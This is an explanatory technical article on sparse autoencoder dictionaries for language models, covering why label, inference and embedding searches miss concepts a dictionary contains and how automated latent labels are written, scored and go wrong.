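# How searches of sparse autoencoder dictionaries miss concepts the dictionary contains

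## Sparse dictionaries and what it means to find a concept in one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is called a latent (or often a "feature"), and an SAE's full set of latents is its dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and sadness, along with others that they connected to deception and to security flaws in code.

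Safety researchers can use such a dictionary to look up a worrying concept and see when it is active. If a search finds a latent, they can test it, but a failed search is much harder to interpret because the concept may be missing from the dictionary or the searcher may have missed it.

### From activations to latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of $n$ numbers, the activation vector $x$. In the models that the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, $n is between 2,048 and 5,120. A single number seldom means much. Templeton and colleagues start from the usual explanation that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to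 each other. Both claims are hypotheses, and an SAE is useful only as far as they hold.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on a large open collection of SAEs, write the two halves of an SAE as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The first formula is the encoder. For each of $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$, it takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a constant. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. In the version that McDougall and colleagues use, called JumpReLU, latent $i$ keeps its value if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise becomes exactly zero. So a concept that is only weakly present in the activation can leave its latent at zero. The second formula is the decoder. It rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$, the sum of each latent's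 direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{dec}$) multiplied by that latent's value, plus a constant. Ideally, a sentence about baseball would produce a high value for a baseball latent and nonzero values for a few dozen others representing grammar, tone and so on.

Training adjusts all these weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero latents and $\lambda$ is the amount each one adds to the loss. For the SAEs they released, McDougall and colleagues mostly replaced this count with a quadratic penalty around a target number of active latents. Templeton and colleagues penalised the sum of the latents' values, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, shrinking the values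 and lengthening the directions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The Qwen Team instead keep the 50 or 100 largest values and set the rest to zero.

The loss contains no term for human concepts, so baseball gets its own latent only if that latent lowers the loss. Training may divide the subject some other way. The error $e = x - \hat{x}$ contains whatever the dictionary fails to capture, and it can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% lay outside the dictionary. This share of variance does not translate into a share of concepts, but it leaves room for concepts that no latent tracks.

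Current open dictionaries are large. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, hundreds of SAEs for two of its Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers the entire Gemma 3 family. For it, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 256,000 latents on every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and went up to about a million latents on four layers of each. Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active at a time, in the model card *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*. At the larger size, fewer than one latent in 4,000 is active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary had about 34 million latents, but 65% of them were "dead", meaning they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens.

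Nobody can read through that many latents, so researchers have a language model write a short description of each one, called a label, based on example texts. These labels can be wrong.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Saying that a dictionary contains baseball could mean that some latent detects baseball, so that it is active on text about the game and inactive on other text. It could also mean that some latent produces baseball, so that the model starts writing about the game when a researcher raises the latent's value.

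Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, measured detection with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts with labels such as "baseball" and "mlb" (Major League Baseball). They counted a post as a hit for a latent if the share of the post's tokens on which the latent was active passed a threshold. They then compared the hits with the tags by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of hits that carry the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that are hits). For example, if 50 posts are tagged "baseball" and a latent picks out 45 posts, 40 of them tagged, precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84. A latent for sport in general would have high recall but low precision, and a latent for only the major leagues would have high precision but low recall. They also adjusted the score so that rare and common tags were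 comparable.

The tags used to judge latents have errors of their own. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that users tend to leave side topics out of their tags, so a latent's correct response to a passing mention of baseball would count as a false positive.

To change what a model writes, which researchers call steering, Jørgensen and Hansen fix latent $i$ at a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuild the activation and add back the error $e$. The terms for all the other latents cancel, and the model continues from

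$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i.$$

Detection thus depends on the encoder's weights, and steering on the decoder's direction and what the later layers do with it, so a latent can do one well and the other poorly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents of Gemma 2 on both. Their input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction most promotes. Their output score measures how much amplifying the latent boosts those promoted tokens. Few latents scored high on both. One latent that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero; amplifying it moderately had no steering effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it steered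 the model to a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Its input score of 0 means that the tokens that most strongly activate it differ from the tokens it promotes, but doesn't show that it ignores hair.

The gap also appears when the latent has a label. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested ten concepts, each of which was the label of one latent, so there was no doubt about which latent to use. Steering with these latents scored 0.42 for relevance to the concept but 0.02 on a measure that also required coherent text. Directions that an AI agent built from pairs of contrasting sentences scored 0.78 and 0.20. The labels may explain some of the latents' poor scores. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from latents they had matched to human tags, close to the level of a light form of fine-tuning. Most of the gain remained when they dropped the one selection step that used effects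 on output. So a latent that detects a concept well can also steer well, if the evidence of detection is good enough. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies vision models, reports the reverse mismatch and classes about 25% of one SAE's units as effective for steering but hard to interpret.

Most searches start from text, so the relevant sense of containing a concept is detection. In this sense, a dictionary contains a concept if one latent or a small, stated group of latents tracks it on labelled text to a stated accuracy. Almost any concept would qualify if the required accuracy were low enough, or if the group drawn from 256,000 latents were large enough.

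### The steps of a search

To search a dictionary, the searcher defines a concept, turns it into a query or a set of test texts, scores every latent, shortlists the top few, inspects those and decides whether any of them matches the concept. Defining the concept involves choices, such as whether "baseball" includes softball or a novel about a retired pitcher.

Four procedures are in common use, and they differ mainly in where the score comes from.

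- In a label search, the searcher matches a query against the labels, as visitors can do with the "Search Explanations" box on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page, part of a public site for browsing dictionaries.
- With top-activating texts, the searcher reads the passages on which a latent reaches its highest values and judges what they have in common.
- With contrasting texts, the searcher runs one set of texts that has the concept and one that lacks it, and ranks latents by the difference in their average activation.
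- With attribution, the searcher starts from something the model wrote and estimates how much each active latent contributed to it.

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how completely their dictionaries covered families of concepts such as cities and physicists. They gave the model a short prompt naming each concept and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote labels for the five, and a human rater judged whether any label picked out the concept specifically. A label about mid-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman failed, while one about mid-century physicists and "especially" Feynman just passed.

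Any step of a search can miss a latent that tracks the concept well. In this search, the average token had somewhat under 300 active latents, and the rater saw labels for only five. A latent ranked sixth counted as missing, and so did one ranked second with a vague label. A negative verdict is therefore a claim about the whole dictionary based on a few latents, whereas anyone can check a positive verdict by testing the latent on new text.

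### Four states behind "not found"

The simplest reason a search for baseball might find nothing is that the model does not represent baseball at all, as with a small model trained only on source code. It is also common for a model to represent a concept, but not at the layer and token where the searcher looks. Each SAE reads a single layer, and information in a language model flows only forwards through the text. In "The bat flew out of the cave", the activations at "bat" therefore contain no information from "flew".

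The model may also represent baseball when the dictionary does not. In that case, the model can explain the infield fly rule, but no latent tracks the game, and the information sits in the error $e$ or in latents that also respond to many other things. There is good evidence that dictionaries have such gaps. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. Paulo and Belrose (cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026) found that SAEs with different random starting points shared only 30% of their latents, so a concept missing from one dictionary may well have a latent in another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces the problem to the directions that SAEs learn, which it found to be substantially wrong. An algorithm given the true directions recovered the underlying concepts almost perfectly.

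How often a dictionary lacks a latent for a concept depends on the concept. Templeton and colleagues compared chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For their largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. Baseball must be mentioned far more often than that. In the vision study on concept bottlenecks, one SAE captured 96.3% of the concepts in a small, well-defined set. If a search of a large dictionary fails to find a concept as ordinary as baseball, it makes sense to suspect the search before concluding that the concept is missing.

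That suspicion points to the third possibility, that one latent in the dictionary represents baseball but the search missed it. Perhaps the latent is labeled "sports statistics", or it ranked eleventh and the searcher checked only the top ten. This is a missed concept in the strict sense. A procedure's search recall is the share of the dictionary's concepts that it finds.

Or the dictionary may hold baseball only across several latents, such as one each for pitching, the World Series, ballparks and batting averages. Each has high precision but low recall, so none meets the threshold alone, though the group does. Wider dictionaries make this more likely by splitting broad concepts. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Latents can also jointly specify a concept that none of them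 is about. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together are enough to specify New York City. Not every concept breaks up in this way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), on image models, matched concepts first to single latents and then to groups, in dictionaries of 256 and 2,048 latents. For "giraffe", the four most strongly activating images were correct in every case.

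The best-known negative result shows how hard it is to tell afterwards why a search found nothing. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than the dictionary. Dictionaries are less likely to have latents for rarer concepts, which supports their reading, since some boroughs seldom come up in text. But the model's ability to list the boroughs shows only that it represents them somewhere, not necessarily in the middle layer, which the SAEs read. The search also looked at only five latents per borough and required one label to single the borough out, so it would have missed a borough whose latent came sixth or one that the dictionary specifies through two or three latents together. The 60% is better read as a rough lower estimate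 of the share of boroughs the dictionary contains.

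## How automated labels are made and how they go wrong

A label search can find a concept only if the right latent's label describes it. The method for writing labels automatically comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons, the model's own units, before SAEs were in wide use. GPT-4 read texts on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all texts about the stated concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring explanations.

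*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to SAEs and made it cheap enough to use on whole dictionaries. The accompanying software, Delphi, is now a common baseline.

### From activating texts to a scored label

The pipeline starts by running the model over a large body of text and recording where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents were never active on this text, compared with 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. Latents with no activating texts can't be labelled, so the choice of text alone can make some latents impossible to find by searching labels.

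For each remaining latent, the software picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the tokens that activated the latent and notes how strongly each did so. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then writes a description of what the snippets have in common. Snippets this short make it hard to recognise a latent that tracks something spread over a whole page, and Paulo and colleagues expect their labels to capture such latents poorly. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be short and specific but to leave out much of what activates the latent, while labels based on the full range of activations can become too vague to mean much.

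Another language model then scores the label. In detection, it uses the label to predict which passages in a set activate the latent. In fuzzing, it uses the label to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. A label with the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. An example is the label "the word 'bank'" for a latent that is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers.

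In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages that activated its latent, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and 100 that did not. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as the older method, which predicts a value for every token. Their scores also agree reasonably well with human ratings of the labels, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for the older method.

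Since then, the labellers have improved. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o mini, but the site also offers labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers have built systems that test a label on new text before accepting it, and others that look at what a latent makes the model write. Most of these systems still use the basic procedure of summarising a few snippets.

### What each error does to a search

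A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, illustrates two common labeling errors with a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, and the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow.

A label that is too broad hides a specific concept. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B for the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia labeled it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A model wrote a sentence about a web page to fit this label, but it did not activate the latent. A sentence about Dart's core library activated it more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records. Someone searching the labels for "Dart" would miss this latent because its label doesn't contain the word. A search for "programming" may return it, but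 among so many others that the searcher has no reason to pick it out.

Labels can also be too narrow, which can cause searches for the general concept to miss the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tested labels on a wide range of texts and found an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. Texts that fitted a label usually activated the latent, but about a third of the activating texts did not fit the label. The labels mainly reflected the strongest examples, which often came from one or a few languages. A latent for legal terms in twenty languages could therefore be labelled as French law, and someone searching for legal language in general might pass over it.

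Some latents have false labels, so no sensible query finds them. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied Delphi's labels in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, found a latent for nouns related to television whose label was about the preposition "on", presumably because the snippets were full of phrases like "on TV". Another latent was active on tokens ending in "u", but its label was "short substrings".

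It is not always clear whether a label is false or merely broad. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a latent for the word "Hates" in film titles, which GPT-5 had labelled as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". "Hates" is such a verb, so the label fits the examples. But the latent stayed at zero on a sentence with three other verbs of this kind, and rose to about four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records on a list of invented film titles containing "Hates". It is unclear from this list whether the word would also activate the latent outside a title. Whether the label is false or broad, a search for "hate" or "film titles" misses the latent.

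A label based on the text that activates a latent may also miss the latent's main effect, which can be on what the model writes next. EleutherAI describes a latent that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern, but promoted "her", "she" and "herself" as the next token. A label based on the activating texts would be about function words. Such a latent may not count as containing the concept of female pronouns, because it is active before the pronoun rather than on it. But it may be the latent to look for if a safety researcher wants to know when a model is about to write something.

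Finally, a label for a polysemantic latent may name one meaning and leave out the others. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a unit in a Qwen3-4B transcoder, a close relative of an SAE, that is active on "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". If its label mentioned only amnesty, the unit would appear in a search for pardons but not in one for the astronaut Armstrong. Someone who found the unit would also need to know about the other words to understand its activations.

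### How often labels fail

The most direct evidence comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who manually checked the labels for the first 50 latents of a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They generated the labels using Delphi with Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared each with one written by a person. A label had to cover most of the latent's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the output and fit into one or two short sentences. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed on at least one count. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven did not mention that the latent mainly affected the output, two were false, and three were unclear or too long.

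The last three matter least for a search. One of them is an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough, and a query about dates could still match it. If these three are not counted as failures, the failure rate is 32%. With only 50 latents in the sample, the original count is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 26% to 52%. A latent with a failed label may also still match some queries, so none of these figures is the share of concepts that a label search would miss.

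Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested many more labels in *FADE*, using a language model as the judge. They drew 1,000 latents at random from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and gave each latent's label four scores.

- For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score reflects how well the latent's activation separates them from random natural texts.
- For responsiveness, a language model judges whether natural texts express the labelled concept, and the score reflects how well the activation separates those that do from those that don't.
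- Purity uses the same judgements but drops when texts without the concept are among the strongest activations, as happens with a polysemantic latent.
- Faithfulness is the largest increase in concept-related output that changing the latent's value can produce.

Clarity and responsiveness are both $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the chance that a text with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a text without it. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. A clarity of 0.43 corresponds to a $P$ of about 0.72, so more than a quarter of the time, a text written to fit such a label would not activate the latent more strongly than a random text.

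The labels were weakest on clarity. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of latents whose labels scored low on clarity but fairly well on responsiveness and purity. These labels are nearly right. For example, one latent labeled "belt" was active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having three wins under one's belt. A search for experience or achievements would miss this latent, and a search for clothing would wrongly return it.

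The clarity of Neuronpedia's labels was 0.43 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents but only 0.29 for one of 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because the larger dictionary splits concepts into finer ones, which are harder to put into words. Larger dictionaries, which are more likely to contain a rare concept, may therefore have less reliable labels. A better prompt raised clarity to 0.57 for the smaller dictionary and 0.46 for the larger, although Puri and colleagues had used their own scores to help tune that prompt.

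### Why a good score need not protect a search

Trusting only labels with high detection scores does not reliably exclude bad ones, because a vague label can also score well. In the usual test, the passages that do not activate the latent are random, and a random passage seldom has anything to do with even a vague label.

Suppose a share $r$ of the activating passages fits the label, and a share $q$ of the non-activating ones does too. With equal numbers of both, and a scorer that applies the label correctly, the detection accuracy is

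$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r + 1 - q).$$

A vague label can score higher than a precise one. Suppose a latent for Dart is labelled "programming" and 5% of random passages contain code. All the activating passages fit the label, so $r = 1$, $q = 0.05$ and the accuracy is 97.5%. The label "Dart" has $q = 0$, but some 32-token snippets of Dart look like any other code. If the scorer fails to recognise one in ten snippets, $r$ drops to 0.9 and the accuracy to 95%.

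If the non-activating passages were all code in other languages, the label "programming" would fit them all too. With the same latent and labels, the accuracy of "programming" would fall to 50%, no better than guessing, while "Dart" could stay near 95%.

Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts also hides how rare activations are. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical latent activates on less than 0.01% of contexts. If 5% of all passages are code and 0.01% activate the Dart latent, then only one in 500 passages that fit the label "programming" activates it. EleutherAI called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and tried taking harder ones from latents with similar directions. Paulo and colleagues also say that the choice of non-activating texts needs more work.

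Careful labels have scored lower than automated ones in practice. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label 27 latents using all of Neuronpedia's tools, including steering. The researchers' labels averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The human label also included "thus far" and "to date", which activate the latent too, and scored 59%. For another, the human label correctly described the latent as anticipating a word related to applications, and scored 55%. Delphi's label, which Parkhamchuk and Payne consider wrong, scored 85.5%.

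Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence here that the quality of the latents limits the scores more than the quality of the labels does. The human labels don't support this well, since simpler labels for the same latents scored much higher. More likely, the scorer had trouble applying long descriptions with several conditions. Either way, sorting labels by detection score would put some of the most accurate ones at the bottom.

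A second kind of test has a language model write new texts from the label and checks whether they activate the latent. The results again depend heavily on how strict the comparison is. He et al. ran two versions on Neuronpedia's default labels for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the lenient version, a label passes if five sentences written to fit it activate the latent more on average than five sentences on unrelated subjects, and 63% of the labels passed. In the strict version, a sentence passes if it activates the latent to at least half of the latent's highest recorded value, and only 21% of the sentences passed.

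The strict version catches vague labels, because most sentences about programming have nothing to do with Dart. But it can pass labels that are too narrow. Every sentence written from "'stop' after 'don't'" could activate the latent in EleutherAI's example, and the test would not show that "won't stop" also activates it. The test can just as easily pass a label that names only one of a latent's several meanings. Detection over the full range of activations can catch both errors, so a label that does well on both tests is much safer than one that does well on only one.

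### Labels based on what a latent promotes

None of these tests helps with latents that matter mainly for output, because the labels describe only the text that activates a latent. Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for latents with poor fuzzing scores to have effects on the output that are easier to describe. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases labels on the output, using two methods. The first multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for every possible next token, and takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second raises the latent's value on 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

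They tested the labels on both input and output. The input test was the lenient one that He and colleagues later adopted. For the output test, the model wrote one set of texts while the researchers amplified the labeled latent and two sets while they amplified random other latents. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test and those from promoted tokens on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.

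A latent's input and output labels often differ enough to affect a search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 Gemma 2 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One latent had the input label "References to political events and milestones", but its output label was about days, weeks and months. A search for units of time would find it only through the output label. Another latent was active on texts about business competition and promoted the word "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

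Output labels also exist for latents that have no activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens they promote. The prompts activated 62% of the latents that read the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those that read the output of individual sublayers. Nearly three quarters of the activated latents responded to a prompt that was just the start-of-text marker and a single token, and only 70 responded to a sentence that a language model had written. So some latents listed as dead can be activated, but most of these activations give little reason to think that the latent tracks a concept in ordinary text.

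Output labels can only describe what shows up in the model's vocabulary, so they miss, for instance, latents that track a position in the text. They are also worse at describing what activates a latent. In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, labels from promoted tokens scored higher than Neuronpedia's for faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) but lower for clarity (0.38 against 0.43). Output labels are therefore best used as a second set of labels to search alongside the first.

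### What relabelling with stronger models repairs

The obvious remedy for bad labels is to have a better model write new ones. He et al. compared Neuronpedia's default labels with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and their own system, SAEExplainer. To build SAEExplainer, they first trained a language model to turn a latent's direction into a label. The model then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand latents, and they measured how strongly texts based on each candidate activated the latent. They then trained the model for two more rounds to prefer candidates whose texts activated the latent strongly over plausible candidates whose texts activated it less.

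They tested all four sets of labels on 300 latents per layer that were held out from training. The table shows the percentage of sentences that passed the strict test, which required reaching half of the latent's highest recorded value.

| Model and layer | Default (GPT-4o mini) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21 | 40 | 39 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28 | 49 | 49 | 55 |
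| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34 | 56 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38 | 44 | 35 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 27 |

In the two smaller models, a stronger labeller produced much better labels. The new labels also helped people more. Three annotators saw a label and two texts on similar subjects, and had to choose the one text that activated the latent, which is close to what a searcher uses a label for. Out of 50 latents, they averaged 31 correct answers with the default labels, 37 with GPT's, 41 with Claude's and 44 with SAEExplainer's. Guessing would give 25, so with the default labels they were not far above chance.

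Better labels are also easier to tell apart. He and colleagues compared all pairs among 2,000 latents of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many were also in the 10% with the most similar labels. The share would be 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. It was 16% for the default labels, 7% for Claude's and 4% for SAEExplainer's. When unrelated latents have similar labels, a query returns more wrong latents, and the right one can be left off the shortlist.

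Testing can improve labels even without a stronger model. In SAGE, Han and colleagues had GPT-5 form four hypotheses about a latent, write texts to test them, look at the activations, and then keep, revise or drop each hypothesis. They compared the resulting labels with Neuronpedia's, which GPT-5 had also written from the same kind of top examples. Averaged over twelve layers in three models, the share of new sentences that strongly activated the latent was 0.59 with SAGE's labels and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's. One of Neuronpedia's labels was about English contractions with "n't". In SAGE's tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, so GPT-5 narrowed the label to "can't".

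With only ten latents per layer, the individual figures are rough. SAGE and SAEExplainer also improve their labels by checking them against activations on newly written text, which is very close to what the strict test measures. The gains are smaller on other scores. When Han and colleagues had a model use the labels to predict activations on existing text, the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent, which did slightly worse than Delphi on detection and fuzzing. They noticed its labels drifting towards Delphi's style because that style scored well.

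Relabelling with stronger models does little to make labels describe a latent's effect on output. In the output test, the default labels led to the right set of texts 59% of the time on average over the six layers in the table, and the labels by Claude and GPT-5 about 62% of the time. The stronger models weren't shown these effects, so they couldn't describe them. They also still write some false labels. GPT-5, for example, took the "Hates" latent for one about verbs. In the largest model, GPT-5's labels were no better than the default at layer 10, and at layer 22 even SAEExplainer's failed the strict test most of the time. Training for high activations may also make labels narrower. When He and colleagues let SAEExplainer choose from more candidates, its score on the strict test went up, but its score on output went down.

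The snippets cause other problems, whoever reads them. If they show only the strongest activations, the labeller has no information about the weaker ones, and if they show only one meaning of a polysemantic latent, the label omits the others. Labels assigned from human-tagged data, like those of Jørgensen and Hansen, avoid some of these problems, but only for concepts that someone has tagged.

Labeling a whole dictionary with an agent is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million latents would cost $200, or about $50 for a dictionary of 256,000. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, or roughly $100,000 to $435,000 for the same dictionary. A searcher can afford to run such an agent on a shortlist of 20, but if the shortlist came from the old labels, a relevant latent with a bad label is probably not on it.

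## Searching the labels for a concept

A label search can miss a concept even if every label in the dictionary is accurate, because the searcher's description of the concept may be worded differently from the labelling model's description of the latent. The search works only if the two descriptions are similar enough to put the right latent on the shortlist.

### Kinds of query

A keyword search lists every label that contains a given word. Anyone who has downloaded the labels can run one in a line of code, but a search for "lying" won't return a label that uses the word "dishonesty" instead.

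An embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search tool does this for the query $q$ and for every label $l$, and ranks the labels by

$$\text{sim}(q, l) = \frac{q \cdot l}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert l \rVert}.$$

Neuronpedia offers a search by semantic similarity over some 50 million latents and other vectors. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, add an optional second step, in which a language model reorders the closest labels by relevance. They use the chosen latents to find documents with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", one relevant latent was labeled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", and the search returned a text that kept repeating the same French phrase. An ordinary embedding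 search of the documents returned a text about repetitive loops.

In the third kind of query, an inference search, the searcher enters a passage that contains the concept. The tool runs the passage through the model and lists the latents most active on it. The ranking doesn't use labels, but most searchers still read them to decide what each latent represents, so a bad label can lead them to reject the right one.

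The ranking also depends on the settings. Neuronpedia's documentation gives the example of a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. By default, the tool ranks latents by their highest activation anywhere in the sentence. Ranking them by their activation on the two words of the title gives a different list, with a latent active on "Great" at the top. A newer version, which Lin introduced in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025), ranks latents by how many tokens they are active on. For a text about the Magna Carta, the top result was a latent labeled "historical references", which was active on 14 tokens. A latent for the Magna Carta itself might be active only where the text names the charter, and so rank much lower.

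### A query worked through

Suppose a researcher wants to find a latent for the concept of looking for something, as in "She looked everywhere for her keys". Neuronpedia has pages for three latents that seem relevant, each from a different model, and two of these latents have more than one label. The table shows which labels a keyword search would return if matches inside longer words count.

| Latent | Labelling model | Label | "search" | "seek" | "looking for" |
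|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6463, Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | GPT-4o mini | terms related to searching and seeking out information or objects | yes | yes | no |
| 6463 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Search" or "searching" preceding a preposition | yes | no | no |
| 6463 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | search for | yes | no | no |
| 9246, GPT-2 small | GPT-3.5 Turbo | phrases related to the act of searching or looking for something | yes | no | yes |
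| 9246 | GPT-4o mini | instances of the word "search" and its variations | yes | no | no |
| 5946, Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini | terms and phrases related to searching and search queries | yes | no | no |

The query "search" matches all six labels, but "seek" and "looking for" match only one each, and "look for" matches none. A tool that matches only whole words would miss the two labels that contain "searching" but not the word "search". Relabelling can also remove a match. The query "looking for" matches latent 9246's GPT-3.5 label but not its newer label from GPT-4o mini.

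An embedding search should do better, since "look for" and "search for" mean nearly the same thing. But the researcher still won't know which of the labels is right. Two of the labels for latent 6463 are about the word "search", while the third is about seeking in general. If the narrower labels are right, the sentence about the keys will not activate the latent, and the researcher has found a latent for a word rather than for the concept. To find out, the researcher can run that sentence through the model, along with some sentences that contain "search".

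### Misses that better wording does not fix

An accurate label can describe a latent at a different level from the one the searcher has in mind. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer the same questions in different tones, and looked for latents whose frequency differed most between the sets of answers. For the "organized" tone, one of these latents was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". The label may well describe the texts that activate the latent accurately, but few people searching for "organized" would pick it from a list.

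Inference searches can also miss general latents when dense ones are hidden. Some latents are active on so much text that they clutter every list, so Lin's tool can hide any latent whose density, the share of text on which it is active, exceeds a threshold. This risks hiding the latents for broad concepts. Lin raised the threshold when searching with a series of words beginning with "z", because a general latent should be active more often than one for "zebra". The search found a latent that seemed to respond to all the words entered, and further testing showed that it was active on all 427 words beginning with "z" in a Scrabble list.

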